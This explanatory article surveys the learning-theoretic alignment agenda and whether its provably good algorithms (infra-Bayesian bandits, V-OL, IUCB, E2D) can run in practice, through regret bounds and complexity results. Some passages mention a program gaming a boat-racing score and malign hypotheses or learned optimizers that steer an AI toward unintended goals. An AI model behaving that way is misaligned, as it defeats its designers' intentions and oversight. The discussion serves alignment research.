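# Can the learning-theoretic agenda's provably good algorithms be run in practice?

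## What the learning-theoretic agenda sets out to build

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals, and to design a powerful AI whose good behaviour can be proved from that theory. Vanessa Kosoy first described the programme in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Its tools come mostly from learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computing a machine needs to learn something. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for funding to hire a third researcher, Kosoy put the team at two people, herself and Alex Appel, and its spending over the previous year at about 400,000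 dollars.

Companies that build the leading AI systems work the other way round. They train a neural network on data, test it, and change the training when they find a fault. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said this is reasonable for faults that people can survive and correct, but that nobody would be left to try again after a fault that killed everyone. She also distrusts extrapolation from tests, because a trend in today's systems may break when the systems grow or the algorithm changes, and without a theory of why the trend held, nobody can predict where it will break.

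A proof would not make an AI's safety certain, because the assumptions of the mathematical model might not hold for the real machine. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone whose password is their birthday. But checking those assumptions is at least a narrower task than checking whether the AI is safe. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, calls the approach "desiderata-first" because Kosoy writes down the properties that a safe AI should have and then looks for algorithms that provably have them, whereas many other safety researchers start from the algorithms they expect people to build.

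The theory could be useful in ways other than producing new algorithms. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy also hoped for a theory of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) that would connect with the theory of agents, so that researchers could prove things about the networks themselves. Without such a theory, engineers could still design networks by analogy with simpler algorithms that do have proofs. Replacing deep learning altogether with new algorithms is the most ambitious option, and the one for which it matters most how much computation the algorithms need.

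### Regret

The theory deals with an agent that repeatedly acts and observes the result. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. The agent does not know at the start which environment it is in. Its hypothesis class is the set of environments it considers, and its prior is the weight it gives each one before seeing any data.

Regret measures how much reward an algorithm loses through this ignorance. It is the reward that the best policy for the true environment would have earned, minus the reward that the algorithm earns. For example, a learner might choose between two slot-machine levers, or "arms", without knowing which is better. One arm gives an average reward of 0.6 per pull and the other 0.5, so each pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the learner's expected regret. If the learner pulls the worse arm in 300 of 1,000 rounds,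 its expected regret is 300 × 0.1 = 30. Its expected total reward is 570, compared with 600 for a player who knew the better arm from the start.

A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret, usually as a function of the number of rounds. Some regret is unavoidable, since the learner has to try both arms to find out which is better, so what matters is how fast it grows. A learner that always picks arms at random loses 0.05 per round on average, so its regret after n rounds is 0.05n and it never improves. If regret instead grows with the square root of n, a learner with a regret of 30 after 1,000 rounds has a regret of 300 after 100,000. Its average loss per round has dropped from 0.03 to 0.003, and the share of its pulls spent on the worse arm has dropped from 30% to 3%. Whenever regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and in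 the long run the algorithm does about as well per round as if it had known the true environment from the start. Kosoy defines learning in this way, so that an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact.

The guarantee covers only reward. Kosoy mentioned to Petillo a well-known program that "won" a boat-racing game by driving in circles, because the score it maximized didn't measure what its designers wanted. An algorithm with lower regret would only have driven in circles more efficiently. The agenda therefore also includes a proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, in which the AI would infer its user's values and pursue them.

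### AIXI and its five problems

Kosoy starts from AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations. Its prior, the Solomonoff prior, gives shorter programs more weight, which is one way to formalize Occam's razor. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as data come in and always chooses actions that maximize its expected reward.

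No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs in its prior never halt and no general method can tell which ones. Even a single hypothesis can therefore require unlimited computing. Kosoy explained to Petillo that the number of hypotheses is not the obstacle. Efficient algorithms can learn Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are environments with a set of states where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, even though the space of possible MDPs with a given number of states is exponentially large.

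*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out five problems with AIXI, of which this is the first:

1. Computational resources. Putting a time limit on the programs usually makes the agent computable but still hopelessly slow. Fast algorithms do exist for small MDPs, but small MDPs are too crude to describe the real world. Kosoy hopes for a "frugal" prior that would be rich and fast at once.
2. Guarantees for a particular environment. AIXI does best on average over its whole ensemble of possible worlds. We live in one world, and an average is no assurance about it.
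3. Values that concern unobserved things. AIXI's reward depends on what it observes, while a person can care how many people have malaria without ever seeing them.
4. The agent's privileged position. AIXI judges a hypothesis by how simply it describes the agent's own observations. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, and the equations for the colours on somebody's retina would be horribly complicated.
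5. Recognizing agents. AIXI is a recipe for an ideal agent. It gives no way to look at an existing system, such as a human being, and work out whether it is an agent and what it wants.

The first two bear most directly on whether provably good algorithms could be run in practice, and they conflict. A guarantee is more useful when the hypothesis class is broad, but a broader class takes more computing time.

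### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Most theorems about Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy argues that every practical agent is in a nonrealizable setting, where this assumption fails. To plan with a hypothesis, the agent must be able to compute a good policy for it, so its hypotheses have to take fairly little computation to work with. The world takes more computation than that, and it contains the agent's own computer as well as other agents that may be modelling the agent in turn.

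*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's answer to this problem, gives an example with coin flips. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, treats all biases as equally likely, and estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the learner's model is wrong but its estimate settles at one half, which is tolerable. If the flips instead come in blocks that double in length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads, and so on), the estimate never settles. After the first 31 flips, the learner has seen 21 heads and its estimate is 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, which leaves it favouring tails by about two to one just before a block of 64 heads. The learner's uncertainty about the bias still shrinks as it sees more flips, so it grows more confident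 in its estimate even though each block that contradicts the estimate is longer than the last.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that an agent always needs hypotheses it can simulate. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns the size of either the largest group in which every point is linked to every other or the largest group with no links. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, yet a learner can tell which one the function returns with one query, by submitting a network in which all the points are linked to each other. In what seems a fair answer, another participant granted the example but thought such cases contrived. Escaping nonrealizability this way would require a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe.

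Kosoy and Appel's response is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the basic case, this is a credal set, meaning that it is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member). The agent follows the worst-case rule, rating each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set and picking the policy with the highest rating.

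The same introduction illustrates it with a bet. Omega, an extremely good predictor, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a one-half chance that the answer is yes. The agent may answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of his answers expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars per round, so he plays. But Omega predicts his answers and, if he would get either question wrong, asks one that he would get wrong. He wins only if he would be right on both, which has a probability of one quarter, so his average return is actually 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars per round. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the credal set that contains every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. In the worst case over that set, playing loses money and declining yields zero,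 so the agent declines.

The hypothesis here allows for Omega's method without describing it, so the agent can have a guarantee without an exact model of the world. But this also makes the agent cautious. With this credal set as its only hypothesis, it would also turn down an Omega who chose questions by tossing a coin, and would miss five cents a round. Regret is now measured against the best worst-case reward that the right credal set allows. If that set is very wide, a bound on this kind of regret can be true but worth very little.

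### Traps, malign hypotheses and unintended goals

The new algorithms should rule out confident errors caused by a wrong model class. They should also rule out falling into traps, which are states that permanently prevent good performance once entered. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard example. In one environment, a certain first move sends the agent to Heaven for ever and any other move sends it to Hell. In a second environment, the outcomes are reversed. No policy has low regret in both, because the agent learns which environment it is in too late to use the knowledge. The usual algorithms with regret bounds try everything many times, which Byrnes describes as learning about traps the hard way. The usual theorems therefore assume that there are no traps, and infra-Bayesianism does not remove the difficulty.

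A malign hypothesis predicts well but contains an agent that could steer the learner towards its own ends. Such hypotheses can arise because a class of hypotheses broad enough to describe our world can also describe worlds with intelligent beings in them. Kosoy's main example comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In it, simulators feed an AI exactly the observations that ours receives. The hypothesis "I am in that simulation" then predicts as well as the truth does until the simulators choose to send different observations. An AI that gives this hypothesis enough weight may act to suit the simulators.

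With neural networks, the more familiar worry is the learned optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists such hidden optimizers, shifts in the inputs, hostile prompts and badly specified rewards among the reasons a model might do well in training but act unsafely elsewhere. Kosoy regards malign hypotheses and learned optimizers as one problem, because in learning theory the models that a learning algorithm can produce are its hypotheses.

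A regret bound gives some protection here because it limits the total harm that all wrong hypotheses can do, whatever they contain, as long as harm is measured as lost reward. But this protection holds only if there are no traps, because a malign hypothesis may need to mislead the agent only once.

### Observations and computing steps

An algorithm can be efficient in two senses, neither of which implies the other. It is statistically efficient if it needs few observations, and computationally efficient if it needs few computing steps, usually meaning a number polynomial in the size of the problem.

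Suppose a learner has 2^100 hypotheses, one of which is true, and each makes definite yes-or-no predictions. The learner always predicts what the majority predicts, then discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes. But if it has to check the hypotheses one by one, a machine that checks a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years for the first vote. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the opposite case, a game in which the agent must guess a password. A password of 20 binary digits has about a million possibilities, so the agent needs around half a million attempts on average. Any computer can produce the guesses, but no algorithm can reduce the number needed.

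A regret bound by itself concerns only observations, so it can hold for an algorithm that nobody could ever run. Byrnes suspected that infra-Bayesianism might turn out to be like this, but suggested that an agent too slow to build could still serve as a benchmark for faster ones. Kosoy replied with a stronger claim, that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including one that uses neural networks, must have vanishing average regret relative to some natural prior, even if nobody can yet describe that prior.

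She is also flexible about what engineers would finally build. It could range from an algorithm with a proof, implemented in formally verified code, to a system that follows the mathematics only loosely, with an argument that the differences do not matter. The open questions are whether algorithms with these guarantees can run on real computers, for a class of environments rich enough to be useful, and whether the guarantees still hold when engineers approximate the algorithms. Dropping hypotheses to save time may put the true environment outside the class again, and using a trained network to search for a good policy may bring back the learned optimizers that the proofs were supposed to exclude.

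## Theorems on how much experience the algorithms need

Infra-Bayesian agents can learn, at least in simple settings. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a proof for bandits, where every round starts afresh and the outcome depends only on which arm the agent pulls. In the infra-Bayesian version, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm, and an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from that set, possibly a different one every round. With finitely many arms, the agent only has to pull the arm with the best average so far and try the others less and less often. The adversary can't hold an arm's long-run average below the worst case that the true credal set allows, so the agent's long-run average is at least the best of these worst cases. Kosoy proved a similar theorem for environments with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can always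 get from any state to any other.

These theorems show only that average regret eventually vanishes, which could happen after a hundred rounds or after more rounds than anyone could play. Four papers give rates for how fast it falls.

### Games against an unseen opponent

The earliest of the four comes from research on games, not infra-Bayesianism. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies games with states, in which the next state and the reward depend on both players' moves, but one player can't see the other's. That player could not learn the rules even from unlimited play, because the same move in the same state leads to different results depending on the other player's unseen move.

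The hidden opponent can also represent the agent's ignorance of its environment. Each state-action pair then has a set of possible distributions over what comes next, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Kosoy has called this regret bound the most interesting infra-Bayesian one that existed before her own.

Play consists of K episodes of H steps each. There are at most S states at each step, the player has A actions, and each step pays between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the game's minimax value, which is the most that a player who knew the rules could guarantee against the strongest opponent. Once K is at least H³SA, regret against this benchmark is, with high probability, at most about

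H² · (SA)^(1/3) · K^(2/3),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term that does not grow with K. The number of moves open to the opponent doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound holds however many ways the environment has of responding.

Suppose a game has 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions. H³SA is then 100,000, and the bound becomes informative only after roughly that many episodes. With fewer episodes, the bound exceeds 10K, the most a player can lose over K episodes. After 100 million episodes, the bound on the average loss per episode falls to 1 out of a possible 10.

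The algorithm, V-OL, keeps an optimistic estimate of the future reward for each step and state, and a running loss for each action there. On each move it does the following:

1. It draws an action at random from its current policy for the state.
2. It observes the reward and the next state.
3. It moves its estimate for the old state towards the reward plus the estimate for the new state, plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits.
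4. It charges the action with its shortfall from the highest possible return, divided by (roughly) the probability of choosing that action. The division makes up for how seldom it tries some actions.
5. It recalculates the policy so that an action's probability falls exponentially with its running loss.

V-OL takes a number of operations proportional to A on each move, and memory proportional to SAH. Unlike earlier algorithms, it doesn't have to solve a small game for its equilibrium at every step. It also weights recent observations more heavily than the algorithm it is based on does. That algorithm was designed for a program playing against itself, and with its original weights the proof would give a regret bound proportional to K, which is useless.

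A more ambitious benchmark would be the best fixed policy against the moves that the opponent actually made. The worst-case benchmark can be met, but Tian and colleagues show that this one can't be met in general. In some games with only two states and two actions per step, every algorithm's regret over K episodes of H steps is at least of the order of √(2^H · K) or K, whichever is smaller. With 20 steps per episode, no algorithm makes real progress in these games before about a million episodes.

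### Bandits with a continuum of arms

V-OL's bound grows with the number of actions, so it is useless for an agent that chooses from a continuum. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, covers this case for environments without states. In one example, a controller sets the timing of a city's traffic lights every day. People in one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed average, which the controller can learn. The controller has no model of how the trips split between the two destinations, which depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis therefore fixes the average total and allows every split. The controller looks for the timing that minimises waiting times under the worst split.

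In general, the hypothesis is a vector θ with D_Z coordinates. It permits all outcome distributions whose mean satisfies D_W linear equations, and the coefficients of these equations depend on the arm and, linearly, on θ. Kosoy proves that after N rounds expected regret is at most about

R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S,

again leaving out constants and logarithms, plus a term that doesn't grow with N. The number of arms doesn't matter. But R and S (which is not a number of states here) have no counterpart in the ordinary theory of linear bandits.

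S is a generalized sine. In a simple example, the possible mean outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis is a line across it, so the permitted mean outcomes form a chord. S is then the sine of the angle at which the line meets the edge of the disc. If the line runs through the centre, S is 1, and shifting the line sideways by 0.001 hardly changes the chord. If the line is 0.999 from the centre, S is 0.045, half the chord is only 0.045 long, and the same shift can shrink the chord to a single point. A tiny error in the learned equation can then greatly change which mean outcomes the agent's hypothesis permits. The bound is therefore about 22 times worse in the second case.

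R is a generalized condition number. It is large when an arm's equations respond much more strongly to some changes in θ than to others. Noise can then hide an error in θ that matters when the agent pulls a different arm.

Regret really does depend on both S and R. For any number of rounds N, Kosoy constructs a problem with only two coordinates, an S of 1 and an R of about N^(3/2) in which every algorithm has regret proportional to N, so none of them learns. In a second family of problems, regret gets much worse as S approaches zero. But many natural hypotheses avoid both a large R and an S near zero. Suppose that each outcome is a sequence of n events, and that a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of some events given the earlier ones and leaves the rest open. For example, a doctor might know how a drug affects two symptoms but have no usable model of a third. In such cases S is 1 and R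 is at most 4n.

The algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not yet excluded. It picks the most optimistic hypothesis, meaning the one that guarantees the highest reward for its best arm, and pulls that arm repeatedly while averaging the outcomes. Once the average is precise enough to shrink the set substantially, the algorithm discards the hypotheses that disagree with the average by more than the noise could explain, and picks again. Optimism is safe because the agent either gets the guaranteed reward, which is at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees, or gets less and learns that the chosen hypothesis is wrong.

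Each time IUCB chooses a hypothesis, it must search all surviving hypotheses and all arms for the highest worst-case reward, meaning the minimum reward over the permitted outcomes. After every pull, it must also find the surviving hypothesis that disagrees most with the average outcome. Kosoy's analysis leaves out the computation these searches require, and the thesis lists an efficient implementation among its open problems.

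### Equations and inequalities

The thesis requires hypotheses to be equations, and Kosoy has explained why with two toy models that involve no chance at all.

In the first model, an outcome of an arm is possible under a hypothesis h only if it satisfies an equation that is linear in h. The agent always follows the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those it has not ruled out. It makes a mistake only when it receives less than that reward, and the outcome then violates the equation for the hypothesis it followed. All hypotheses that fit the outcome lie in a linear subspace that excludes the one it followed, so the space spanned by the remaining hypotheses loses at least one dimension. With 20 unknown coefficients, the agent therefore makes at most 20 mistakes in total, however many arms it has.

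In the second model, arms and hypotheses are both points on a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1, and the agent sees only its reward. Under hypothesis h, arm a gives a reward of at least h·a, the cosine of the angle between the two points. The best arm is h itself, with a guaranteed reward of 1. Suppose the adversary gives a reward of 1 − ε for every arm whose guarantee is no higher than that. The agent loses only ε per round, but each pull excludes only the hypotheses within a distance of √(2ε) of the chosen arm. Covering the sphere with such regions takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pulls. Making the loss a hundred times smaller therefore takes 10^d times as many rounds, which is a factor of a hundred on an ordinary two-dimensional sphere and ten billion in ten dimensions.

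An equation is informative because a disappointing outcome violates it. With an inequality, the adversary can allow a slightly better outcome than the inequality requires, and the agent can't tell this apart from a different guarantee. Over N rounds, the second model gives a regret of the order of N^(1−2/d), which for large d is hardly better than not learning. The same exponent appears in Kosoy's lower bound for problems with a small S, where the hypotheses are close to inequalities.

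This limit is awkward because much of what people know about the world takes the form "at least" or "at most". The thesis offers a partial workaround, in which the agent records the square and higher powers of its reward along with the reward itself, so a hypothesis can include equations about their averages.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) replaced these separate analyses with a general theory. In its setting, the agent chooses an action, receives an observation and computes its reward from the two. A model assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations. This setting includes games and MDPs that restart after every episode, because one "action" can be a whole policy for an episode and one "observation" can be everything that happens in it.

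The theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning. The coefficient measures how much an agent may have to lose in a round where it learns almost nothing. It depends on the agent's current belief about what each action leads to and on a small number ε. If the agent draws its action from a distribution p, some models would produce nearly the same observations as the belief, with an expected squared Hellinger distance of at most ε². (Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.) The agent's worst-case loss is the most it can lose under any of these models, compared with the best action. The coefficient is the smallest worst-case loss the agent can achieve by choosing p.

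Appel and Kosoy had to change this definition because their models are sets. A model now counts as a look-alike if its set nearly contains the belief, even when the set is much larger. They also soften the cutoff, so that a model at twice the permitted squared distance can still count with half its weight, and call the result the fuzzy coefficient. Their main theorem bounds regret over T rounds by

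2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the fuzzy coefficient for the worst possible belief, β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits the total amount by which they overestimate the reward, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and β grows logarithmically, the first term grows roughly as √T.

Ordinary theory needs no separate α because accurate predictions can't stay too optimistic for long, but with sets of distributions they can. Suppose the true model only requires an arm's reward to be at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is fully consistent with the model, yet it overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

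The Estimations to Decisions (E2D) algorithm achieves the bound. In each round, it gets a prediction from an estimator, computes the distribution p that minimizes the worst loss over the remaining look-alikes, and draws an action from p. It then drops every model whose accumulated disagreement with the predictions exceeds β.

For the predictions, Appel and Kosoy designed an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with a starting stake, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor stays out when the odds fall within its hypothesis's credal set. Otherwise it bets against them, and it gains when the outcome was sufficiently more likely under its own hypothesis. If the odds kept straying outside the true credal set, the true hypothesis's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which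 is impossible. The total error is therefore at most β = ln(2m/δ) for m hypotheses. With a million hypotheses and a δ of 0.01, β is about 19. Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts, and by the same argument α is at most of order √T.

The idea comes partly from Garrabrant induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Both Garrabrant induction and infra-Bayesianism grew out of work on reasoning about facts that one hasn't had time to compute. Kosoy took the connection as a sign that the research is on the right track, though she and Appel think a full account would also need agents that reason about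 their own thinking.

The new theory improves both of the earlier bounds. For linear bandits with credal sets, regret now grows with D_Z, as in the ordinary theory, instead of with its square. For MDPs with credal sets, regret is at most about H · √(S³AT) over T episodes, where S is again the number of states, so the exponent of T falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This second improvement may appear only after a very large number of episodes. The earlier example has 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions. If we scale rewards so that an episode is worth at most about 1, and ignore constants and logarithms, the old bound becomes informative after 100,000 episodes and the new one after H²S³A, or 4 million. The new bound is smaller than the old one only after S⁷A episodes, or 6.4 billion.

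The proof for MDPs replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one made of inequalities. Inequalities are therefore manageable when there are few states and actions, so the trouble in Kosoy's second toy model comes from combining them with a continuum of arms in many dimensions.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret, but it is loose. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring the regret from estimation, while the lower bound grows only as T^(1/2). If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

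The algorithm can still be slow to run. The market has to update a bettor for every hypothesis, so a million hypotheses add only 19 to β but require a million updates per round. E2D must also minimize over distributions of actions against all remaining models, and in an MDP each action is a whole policy. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for MDPs is not computationally efficient, and leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T there.

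### The password game

Kosoy's password game shows that good predictions are not enough if the coefficient stays large. The password has n binary digits, and the right guess earns a reward of 1 while every other guess earns 0. Describing the environment takes only the rules and the n digits, but finding the password takes on the order of 2^n guesses on average, or about half a million for 20 digits and 550 billion for 40.

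Suppose the agent believes that no guess will work. However it spreads its guesses, it tries some password with probability at most 2^(−n). If that password is the right one, the expected squared distance between belief and truth is at most 2^(−n), but the agent loses everything it could have earned. So the coefficient stays at 1 until ε² falls below 2^(−n). With 20 digits there are about a million hypotheses, so β is only about 19, but β/T takes about 20 million rounds to drop below 2^(−20). The agent predicts very well throughout these rounds, because a forecast that the next guess will fail is nearly always right.

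The agent gets no feedback on the way to the answer. If the lock clicked at the first wrong digit, each failure would settle at least one more digit, so 20 digits would take at most 20 failures. The hard games of Tian and colleagues are combination locks without this feedback. The opponent scrambles the states at random in each episode, so the agent can learn about the digits only from the final reward.

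A prior that favours short descriptions therefore does not ensure fast learning. It gives a 20-digit binary password a fairly large weight, about one in a million, but the agent still has to try the passwords one after another.

### Predicting a set of possibilities

In the fourth paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner only makes predictions. One example is a messaging app that learns which emojis to offer. Several may suit a conversation, and the user picks one. A hypothesis h assigns a set of permitted labels to each situation x. The learner also outputs a set of labels, then sees one label y. Its prediction is correct if the set includes y and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. Leaving out y is a mistake of overconfidence, and including a forbidden label is a mistake of underconfidence. The learner may never find out about a mistake of underconfidence.

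Kosoy proves that, for a finite set of labels, every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups. Over N rounds, the best algorithm makes a bounded number of mistakes, about √N, or N in the worst case. In the ordinary theory, where each situation has one correct label, the √N group doesn't exist.

A small example shows where √N comes from. There are 100 situations and two labels, 0 and 1. Both labels are permitted in every situation except one, which is unknown and permits only 1. An adversary shows the first situation up to 100 times, always with the label 1. If the learner keeps predicting "0 or 1", this may turn out to be the special situation, in which case all 100 predictions were mistakes. If the learner at some point predicts "1" alone, the adversary produces a 0, which causes one mistake, and repeats the process with the next situation. Either way, the learner makes at least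 99 mistakes in at most 10,000 rounds.

Kosoy gives two algorithms. The first, AOA, makes the smallest possible number of mistakes. In each round, it considers every set of labels it could predict and every label that could follow, calculates the most mistakes that could still result from each set, and predicts the set with the smallest number. With 20 labels, there are about a million sets to compare, and each comparison requires solving a game that runs to the last round.

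The second algorithm, WAA, is simpler. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight, which grows whenever the prediction includes a label it forbids. The algorithm predicts the labels that hypotheses with nearly all the total weight permit. For a finite class of m hypotheses, it makes at most about p · √(N · log m) mistakes, where p depends on the label sets that the hypotheses use and is never larger than the number of labels. Each round takes one pass through the hypotheses, which is quick for a thousand of them but impossible for 2^100.

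The theory still assumes that the data satisfy some hypothesis in the class, though that hypothesis may leave much about the data unspecified. Kosoy reports that first attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods won't work.

### Where the bounds are good and which algorithms are fast

Regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds in the MDP with few states that restarts after every episode. It grows at the same rate in the bandit whose hypotheses are linear equations, as long as S is not too small and R is not too large. No algorithm can do nearly as well for one-sided guarantees over a continuum of arms, or for anything resembling a password. The agent can't fall into a trap in any of the four papers, because either the rounds or episodes start afresh or the learner only predicts. Bounds for worlds with traps need a further assumption, such as that the agent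 can ask a human.

Even a good bound guarantees only a minimum reward. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects the worst of everything else. It then finds a coin that it values more than an unburnt hand. Its reward now exceeds anything its hypotheses guaranteed, so it can touch the stove and still have low regret. To avoid this, the agent needs further hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen to it. The essay calls the general guarantees so far "pretty weak".

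Of the algorithms in the four papers, only V-OL is efficient in the usual sense: its computation grows modestly with the numbers of states, actions and steps. WAA is fast only when the list of hypotheses is short. IUCB and E2D came with no efficient implementation. Kosoy later remarked of her thesis that the linear case still lacked an efficient algorithm, probably because nobody had got around to finding one rather than because it was very difficult. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give one for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball. It runs in polynomial time with a regret of about √T. They also prove that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so lack of attention was only part of the reason that no efficient algorithm had been found.

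## Theorems on how much computing they need

Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results concern bandits, where the agent's actions have no lasting effects. Planning in a world with states is harder, and for the broadest hypothesis classes no amount of computing is enough.

### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI is uncomputable because some of its hypotheses never halt, but discarding those programs would not solve the problem, because no computable agent does well in every computable environment. For any computable agent, there is a computable environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 1 only for actions that differ from the simulated agent's choice. The agent gets no reward, while a policy that always chooses a different action gets 1 every round. If the agent randomizes, the environment rewards the action the agent is least likely to take. The argument also applies under time limits,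 because an environment allowed slightly more computing time than the agent can still simulate it and withhold the reward.

An agent can instead allow itself much more time than its hypotheses get. It is then computable, but probably still far too slow to run in practice. The reason is one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are short, fast programs that stretch a secret seed of, say, 128 random bits into a long sequence that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips.

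Suppose an agent has to predict such a sequence bit by bit, and the program and its seed take up 5,000 bits. A time-limited Solomonoff prior gives this hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−5,000). An agent that predicted by majority vote, weighted by this prior, would make at most about 5,000 mistakes in total. But no feasible algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, because one that did could be used to tell the sequence from coin flips. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points to recent research that connects one-way functions with the difficulty of finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. The prior depends on these lengths, so a cleverer way of computing it is unlikely to help.

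### Hidden states

Smaller classes can be hard too. In most environments the agent sees only part of the state. Theorists call such an environment a partially observable MDP. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for one is PSPACE-hard, even if the agent knows all the probabilities. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It includes all of NP and probably much more.

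To see why, imagine a logical formula with many clauses. The environment secretly picks one clause at random, and then the variables are set in turn. The environment sets half of them at random, where the agent can see the values, and the agent sets the others. The agent gets a reward if the secret clause is true. It can be certain of the reward only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true whatever values the environment picks. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

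An agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in has a similar problem, because the identity of the true MDP is a hidden state. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, note that exact Bayesian planning is intractable for this reason and propose a measure of difficulty based on how long the agent may need to resolve its uncertainty.

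### Traps

Kosoy asked in *computational complexity of rl with traps* whether planning becomes feasible if the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs. Without traps it does, at least in the long run. The agent can use posterior sampling, which means drawing one MDP from its current beliefs, following the best policy for that MDP for a while, then updating and drawing again. This takes time polynomial in the size of the list. But such an agent will eventually enter any trap there is. With traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, and it remains so if every MDP on the list is deterministic.

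A construction shows why. An agent walks through 100 junctions, turning left or right at each, in one of 400 equally likely worlds. In each world, three turns, at three different junctions, lead to Heaven. An agent that misses all three ends up in Hell, and both places are permanent. The agent knows the three lucky turns of every world but not which world it is in. While it is still walking, it has learned only that none of its turns so far was lucky, so it has only one history to plan for, and its policy is a list of 100 turns. Its chance of Heaven is the share of worlds in which the list contains a lucky turn. A list that works in all 400 worlds is a solution to a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses, and 3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

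If Hell had an exit back to the first junction, the problem would be trivial. The agent could follow any list of turns and, if that failed, take the opposite turn at every junction on the second try. This would work because one of the two lists must contain a lucky turn.

The hardness result holds only if the number of hypotheses grows with the problem. When hypotheses are deterministic, all the agent has learned is which ones it can rule out. It can therefore treat each pair of a state and a set of remaining hypotheses as one larger state and plan as usual. This is easy with 10 hypotheses, which give at most 1,024 sets and about 100,000 pairs, but infeasible with 400, which give up to 2^400 sets.

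### Small tables and linear features

Planning is feasible in an MDP with few states, all of them visible. The standard method keeps a table estimating each state's future reward and repeatedly improves each entry by looking one step ahead. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, one pass over the table takes at most 1,000 × 10 × 1,000, or 10 million, steps. Learning is also feasible if there are no traps.

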